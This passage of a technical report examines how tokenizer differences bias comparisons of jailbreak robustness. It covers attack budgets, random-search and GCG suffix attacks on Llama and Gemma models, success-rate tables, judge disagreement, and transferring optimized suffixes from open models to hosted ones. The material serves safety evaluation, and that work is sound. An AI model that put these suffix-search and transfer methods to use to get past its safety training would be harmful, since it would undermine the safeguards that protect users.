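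Prices can also change while the model's refusals stay the same. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, so $24 would have bought only 800 calls of the same length. With Fable 5.2, input that has recently been processed and stored also costs $0.20 per million tokens, which makes a long opening cheap to reuse. A study that sets a limit in dollars should therefore report the date, the prices and the number of input, output and stored tokens, so that others can recalculate the cost.

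## How far tokenizers distort comparisons between models

The ideal way to measure how much uneven budgets distort a ranking would be to attack several chat models that have identical safety training but different tokenizers. A rougher version of this experiment exists, but it uses models without safety training and tests them on everyday errors instead of attacks.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

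Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with about a billion parameters each, not counting the vocabulary tables. The models' vocabularies range from 259 tokens to about 256,000. When two vocabularies contained the same token, both models started training with the same embedding for it.

The researchers picked simple questions that most of the models could answer, such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers translated them into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish and altered them in ways that imitate real users, such as misspelling words, leaving out accents, typing Turkish on an English keyboard or replacing plain letters with decorative ones. The main measure is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses, so a model that drops from 80 to 60 percent loses a quarter. The table gives this loss for six of the tokenizers, and its last column averages all the kinds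 of alteration, including several not shown.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Decorative characters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 8% | 10% | 18% | 51% | 17% |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 259 | 4% | 14% | 18% | 53% | 22% |
| XGLM | about 256,000 | 10% | 12% | 22% | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 200,019 | 8% | 16% | 19% | 55% | 24% |
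| Gemma 2 | about 256,000 | 14% | 16% | 25% | 57% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 11% | 15% | 24% | 59% | 26% |

Vocabulary size doesn't explain the order. XGLM's figure for decorative characters is low because its tokenizer converts them to plain letters before splitting the text, so the change never reaches the model. The low figure isn't due to how the tokenizer splits words. Without that category, XGLM loses about 23 percent on average, the same as Llama 3.2.

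TokenMonster had the smallest average loss of all fourteen, although its vocabulary comes from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that consistency helps, because this tokenizer limits how many ways the same word can be represented, whereas many others have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front. Part of the advantage may come from a lower starting point. The TokenMonster model answered 88 percent of the unaltered English questions correctly, compared with 98 percent for the Gemma 2 version, and the questions that a weaker model gets right may be the ones that alteration affects least.

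The models with the other thirteen tokenizers all lost between 22 and 27 percent. When the researchers retrained the Llama 3.2 version from two other random starting points, the three runs lost 24, 26 and 27 percent. They report that most differences between tokenizers are statistically significant, but their tests compare only one trained model per tokenizer, so chance in training could still explain much of the ranking.

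Altıntaş and colleagues had trained the fourteen models on equal numbers of tokens, and therefore on unequal amounts of text, so they retrained four of them on identical text. The average loss across the four hardly changed, which supports their view that the amount of training text isn't what makes a model robust. But their order changed. The model with the tokenizer of Comma, an openly licensed language model, lost 4 points less than the Llama 3.2 version when trained on equal numbers of tokens, and 1 point more when trained on equal text.

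Model size also made little difference. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, models with 300 million and one billion parameters both lost 26 percent, and a model with seven billion lost 22 percent.

These results can't be converted into attack success rates, because an attacker would look for the most damaging alterations, and these weren't chosen that way. Steger and colleagues found that a deliberate search for harmful segmentations did far more damage than random segmentation. Such a search could widen or narrow the gap between two tokenizers.

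A tokenizer that helps a model stay accurate despite typos doesn't necessarily help it refuse harmful requests. Garbling a harmful request may confuse the model so much that its answer is useless to the attacker, but it may also get the request past the model's refusal training. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports that eight character substitutions raised the share of unsafe replies from 0 to 19.5 percent in a model without extra robustness training.

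### Byte-level models and noisy text

If splitting words into unfamiliar pieces is the problem, models that read single characters or bytes should cope better with typos. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) tested this in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* by measuring how much the predictions of 18 language models changed as random noise in the input increased. Deleting whole words affected the models almost identically, with a spread between models of 2.0 percent of the average. Replacing single characters raised the spread to 4.8 percent.

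They trace the difference to the tokenizer. At a noise level of 10 percent, replacing one character changed about three tokens, while deleting a word changed between 1.0 and 1.7. The tokenizer's vocabulary determines how a damaged word splits into tokens, so the same typo changes the input differently for models with different tokenizers.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from sentence-embedding models. Under character noise, the spread among nine of them was 14.2 percent, but 5.6 and 8.6 percent within two groups whose members shared a tokenizer. Models in such a group tend to be related in other ways too, so the tokenizer may not account for the whole difference. In a more direct test, four models received the same further training. When a tenth of the characters were replaced, the model that takes characters as input kept 70 percent of its performance, while the three with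 ordinary tokenizers kept between 49 and 55 percent.

The effect looks much smaller for language models. Tao and colleagues found that the choice of model explained 4.6 percent of the variation in how predictions responded to character noise. Nearly all the variation came from the sentence and the particular errors in it.

Reading bytes doesn't guarantee robustness. Altıntaş and colleagues also tested BLT and Bolmo, two designs that read bytes but learn to group them into larger units. The smaller Bolmo model lost 23 percent of its accuracy on noisy English, more than any of the fourteen matched models. Its training data also differed from theirs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reading bytes, but learned groups may break down on unfamiliar spellings much as tokens do.

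Training also affects robustness. According to *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026), a model became more robust to typos when it was trained on text split at several levels of detail, and it gained just as much without a signal indicating the level. Two models with the same tokenizer could therefore differ in robustness because only one was trained on varied segmentations.

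Researchers comparing a byte-level model with a token-based one must also decide what to hold equal. On seven reasoning benchmarks, Lee and colleagues found that the token-based model led by 2.0 points, 46.2 to 44.2 percent, when both models had the same number of parameters and the same training text. It led by 4.5 points when both used the same amount of training computation, which meant the byte-level model was much smaller.

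Careless measurement can reverse which model appears better. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained a token-based model and a byte-level model on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. On identical stretches of program code with the same preceding text, the token-based model needed 0.600 bits per byte and the byte-level model 0.656, so the token-based model predicted the code better. But when the token-based model scored stretches longer than any it had seen in training, its figure rose to 0.843, and the byte-level model appeared to be better.

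The same mistake could affect a perplexity budget in bits per byte. When a prompt is longer than the scorer's training examples, the scorer may reject text that it would accept in shorter pieces. The scorer's tokenizer determines how many bytes fit into its training length.

### Random search against Llama and Gemma models

The results that Boreiko and colleagues got without their filter allow a rough check for real attacks on safety-trained models. Their strongest attack is a random search that swaps tokens in a suffix. Suppose the suffix has 25 tokens, the length that worked best against Gemma 7B in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. The table groups nine of the ten models by tokenizer.

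| Tokenizer | Bits in 25 tokens | ASR of random search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 374 | Llama 2 7B 82%, Llama 2 13B 96%, Vicuna 13B 98% |
| Llama 3 | 424 | Llama 3 8B 95%, Llama 3.1 8B 97%, Llama 3.2 1B 95%, Llama 3.2 3B 94% |
| Gemma | 449 | Gemma 7B 46%, Gemma 2 2B 94% |

The attack succeeded 12 percentage points more often against Gemma 2 2B than against Llama 2 7B. With 300 requests, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, so it is probably not due to chance. Llama 2 may refuse more firmly, but the attacker also had 75 more bits to work with against Gemma, and the data in the table can't separate these two explanations.

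Success rates can differ widely even between models that share a tokenizer. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, so the attacker had 449 bits against each, yet their success rates differ by 48 points, the largest gap between any two models in the table that share a tokenizer. The two sizes of Llama 2 differ by 14 points, more than the gap between Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, which use different tokenizers.

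A larger vocabulary does not go with a higher attack success rate (ASR) either. Gemma 7B has the lowest ASR even though it gives the attacker the most bits. If extra bits help the attacker, correcting for vocabulary size would make Gemma 7B look even safer compared with Llama 2 7B. Without Gemma 7B, the average ASRs for the three tokenizers are 92, 95 and 94 percent.

These results don't show that the tokenizer has no effect, because seven of the nine success rates are between 94 and 98 percent, and the attack succeeds against these models almost regardless of the exact budget. A difference in budget would show up more clearly with a weaker attack or a shorter suffix. A tester could give every model 374 bits by using 22 tokens for the Llama 3 models and 21 for the Gemma models, and measure how far the success rates fall. The tokens would still differ in how much text they hold.

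Changing the attack can reverse the robustness ranking of two models. Random search had a success rate of 97 percent against Llama 3.1 8B and 82 percent against Llama 2 7B. GCG, which also swaps tokens in a suffix, succeeded on 10 percent of requests against Llama 3.1 and 36 percent against Llama 2. If vocabulary size were the main influence on such attacks, both should have succeeded more often against the same model.

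*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which compared seven models, also found a considerable spread among models that share a tokenizer. The overall attack success rate was 17.2 percent for Llama 3 8B, 18.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.8 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. Mistral 7B, which has a different tokenizer, was at 62.0 percent, but safety training differs so much between developers that a gap this large is hard to attribute to tokenization.

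### Other sources of error

Even when the model and attack are fixed, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on details that papers often leave out. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in six configurations, counting the attack on a request as successful if it worked at any step. Each table row after the first lists what they changed.

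| Configuration | ASR |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, strict check for impossible token sequences, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Chat template from the software library Hugging Face Transformers | 85% |
| Token check from nanoGCG | 78% |
| Characters outside plain English text allowed | 73% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A careful researcher might choose any of these setups except the last for the same test, and the rates for those setups range from 71 to 85 percent. Removing the system message lowered the rate by 30 points.

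The number of requests, between 100 and 500 in common test sets, also limits precision. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7 to 58.3 percent, so some of the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance.

The choice of judge also affects comparisons. Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judges, from the HarmBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks, rate more than five million replies. The resulting success rates differed by up to 25 percent for particular attacks and up to 24 percent for particular models. Some of the disagreement was between models derived from the same Mistral 7B, so a judge can favor one model over another even when the two are closely related.

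Training also adds variation to comparisons between methods of making models safer. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, three runs of one training method that differed only in random seed had success rates from 1.0 to 8.0 percent.

### Small effects and systematic ones

One can argue from these numbers that tokenizer effects are minor. Apart from TokenMonster, the matched models of Altıntaş and colleagues differ by at most 5 points. Changing only the chat template moved an ASR by 8 points, and changing the judge can move it by more than 20. A tester with limited time should standardize the template and judge first, since a better unit for suffix length won't correct for a judge that is biased toward one of the models.

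Random errors shrink as testers collect more data, but a tokenizer effect doesn't. At an attack success rate of 50 percent, 300 requests give a margin of error of 5.7 points, and 30,000 requests reduce it to 0.6. If one model looks 3 points weaker because its tokenizer packs more text into 20 tokens, it will still look about 3 points weaker after 30,000 requests. Every benchmark that uses the same token limit may repeat the error, and testers could then mistake the benchmarks' agreement for confirmation.

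This is a good reason not to dismiss the problem, but it applies to other sources of error too. A judge that is too lenient with one model's style also repeats its error on every request, as does a search that aims to make each model begin its reply with "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues point out that models that would naturally agree in other words are harder to attack this way and appear safer than they are. Several of the large errors are also systematic, and they are larger than any that the evidence above attributes to tokenizers in English.

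How much tokenizers distort a comparison depends on the language. In ordinary English, the amount of text per token differs by perhaps 20 percent among most of the tokenizers discussed so far. In Hindi, Serval's token counts for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 differ by a factor of more than three. A token limit that has little effect on an English test could therefore determine the result of a Hindi test.

There is no good formula for correcting a comparison afterwards for differences between tokenizers. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 measures of tokenizers with the benchmark scores of 159 models. None of the measures predicted performance reliably across languages, tasks and groups of models, and combining two of them barely helped. The study did not test resistance to attack, but there is little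 reason to expect a simpler relationship there.

Its results for the fourteen matched models also show how hard it is to isolate a tokenizer's effect. The models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks differed by 4.5 points, and their scores on one benchmark differed by as much as 46. But the models also ranged in total size from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters, because a larger vocabulary needs larger embedding tables. Lopardo and colleagues found that vocabulary size alone doesn't explain the scores, since three models with vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens were spread across the ranking.

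### What to hold equal

A tester who compares models has to keep constant either the attack texts, the budget or the success rate, and each choice biases the comparison in a different way.

Sending the same texts to every model is the simplest option. It works with hosted models, needs no tokenizer and makes the comparison formally even. But if a search found the texts by attacking one model, they exploit that model's weaknesses and suit its tokenizer. For example, a suffix that contains *hath* and was found by attacking a model with toy Tokenizer B relies on the tokens *hat · h*. A model with Tokenizer A receives *h · a · th* instead, and the attack may fail for that reason alone.

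When a suffix is optimized on one model, another model may split it into different tokens, especially if their vocabularies overlap little. Nurlanov and colleagues found that Llama 3's vocabulary contains all the tokens of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that 78 percent of Llama 3's tokens exist in theirs. Only 12 percent of Llama 3's tokens exist in Llama 2's vocabulary. A suffix optimized on Llama 3 is therefore more likely to keep its original tokens on GPT-4 than on Llama 2, which could make Llama 2 look safer.

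Vocabulary overlap is only a rough guide. It counts rare tokens as heavily as common ones, and even tokenizers with identical vocabularies can split a text differently, as the two toy tokenizers do. Similar models may also have the same weaknesses for reasons unrelated to tokens, such as shared training data.

A tester can reduce the bias by collecting texts from searches on several models with different tokenizers and reporting results separately for each source model. If each model does worst on the texts optimized against it, the tester can leave those results out and compare only transferred attacks. Prompts written by people aren't tailored to any one tokenizer, although the writers will usually have tried them on some model first. Any fixed set of texts becomes less useful over time, because developers can train their models to refuse them.

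A fresh search for each model comes closer to what a determined attacker would do. The main decision is then whether to limit the attack by tokens or by characters. A character limit allows the same texts on every model, which a token limit does not, but a search that swaps tokens still explores those texts differently on each model. At the rates for Berlin's sentence about the fox, 80 characters are about 24 Llama 2 tokens with 32,000 options each, or 20 Llama 3 tokens with 128,256 options each. The search can therefore make finer adjustments on Llama 2 and larger jumps on Llama 3. If it fails more often on one of them, the cause may be the search rather than the model's refusals.

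The result depends less on one search method if testers use several kinds of attack and count a request as broken when any of them succeeds. A search that edits characters would also help, since it takes the same steps against every model. Neither approach removes the advantage of a model that happens to be awkward for all the available attacks. GCG and some other strong searches also need a model's internal values, so testers can't run them on most hosted models.

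The remaining choice is to fix the success rate and report the effort needed to reach it, as Ehghaghi and colleagues did with computation at a rate of 50 percent. This avoids an arbitrary limit on effort, but the tokenizer still affects the comparison if effort is measured in FLOPs, prices or token counts rather than calls to the target.

The comparison can also depend on the success rate chosen. The random search that Boreiko and colleagues ran reached only 46 percent success against Gemma 7B, so there is no attack budget to report for 50 percent. There would be one for 40 percent, and it might even be small. Reporting the budget at several success rates shows whether the order of the models depends on the rate chosen.

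Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate when comparing attacks. If one attack succeeds more often but also uses more computation, readers can't tell which is better. Similarly, if an attack succeeds 60 percent of the time on one model after a short search and 70 percent of the time on another after a long search, readers can't tell which model is safer.

### What benchmarks report

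Much of the software for these tests doesn't record the attacker's budget. Of the four other frameworks *AdversariaLLM* compares itself with, it lists StrongREJECT, HarmBench and PandaGuard as having no budget tracking, and garak as recording only the elapsed time of an entire run. *AdversariaLLM* tracks the attacker's effort but not the length of the inputs, though researchers could later decode the token sequences it saves and measure length in characters or with another tokenizer.

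*LatentBreak* (2025) similarly argues that benchmarks lack an attack budget because they don't account for how many tokens each method uses. It reports average prompt sizes for a range of attacks and target models. These averages are useful for comparing attacks on the same model, but to compare across models, a reader also needs to know which tokenizer produced the counts.

Results from developers are harder to check. Beyer and colleagues calculate that some key results in 2024 work by Guan and colleagues, their example of research from a leading AI laboratory, would be statistically inconclusive on public test sets alone. Such laboratories use larger internal test sets, which can give conclusive results, but outsiders can't measure the length of the private prompts in another unit. Developers could partly solve this by reporting the distribution of prompt lengths in characters in the system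 card, the safety report they publish with a new model, without revealing the prompts.

### Models with unpublished tokenizers

When a developer keeps the tokenizer secret, an outsider can still count characters, bytes and calls. These counts are enough for the first design, and for a fresh search that works on text. Beyer and colleagues recommend keeping the current attack as a string that a user could type, even in searches over tokens, so that the result also works as input to a hosted model.

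Token counts are sometimes available without the tokenizer. Serval used Anthropic's counting service, and bills from a provider that charges by the token give approximate counts. A count may include the chat template, but a tester can cancel this out by counting two messages and subtracting one count from the other.

An outsider can learn from such counts how much text fits into a token limit, but little about how the tokenizer splits it. With the toy tokenizers, a count of three for *hath* rules out Tokenizer B, which needs two tokens, but the split could be either *h · a · th* or *h · at · h*. An outsider needs the splits to check whether a token sequence is reachable or to measure edit distance in the target's own tokens, and needs the vocabulary size to calculate a limit in bits.

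To use a token-swapping attack on a hosted model, a tester has to run the search on an open model and transfer the text. The result is then biased toward the open model's tokenizer, and the tester can't tell by how much from comparing vocabularies. One partial check is to run the same search on several open models with different tokenizers. If the hosted model's success rate varies widely with the source of the texts, a single source would have been an unreliable measure of its safety.
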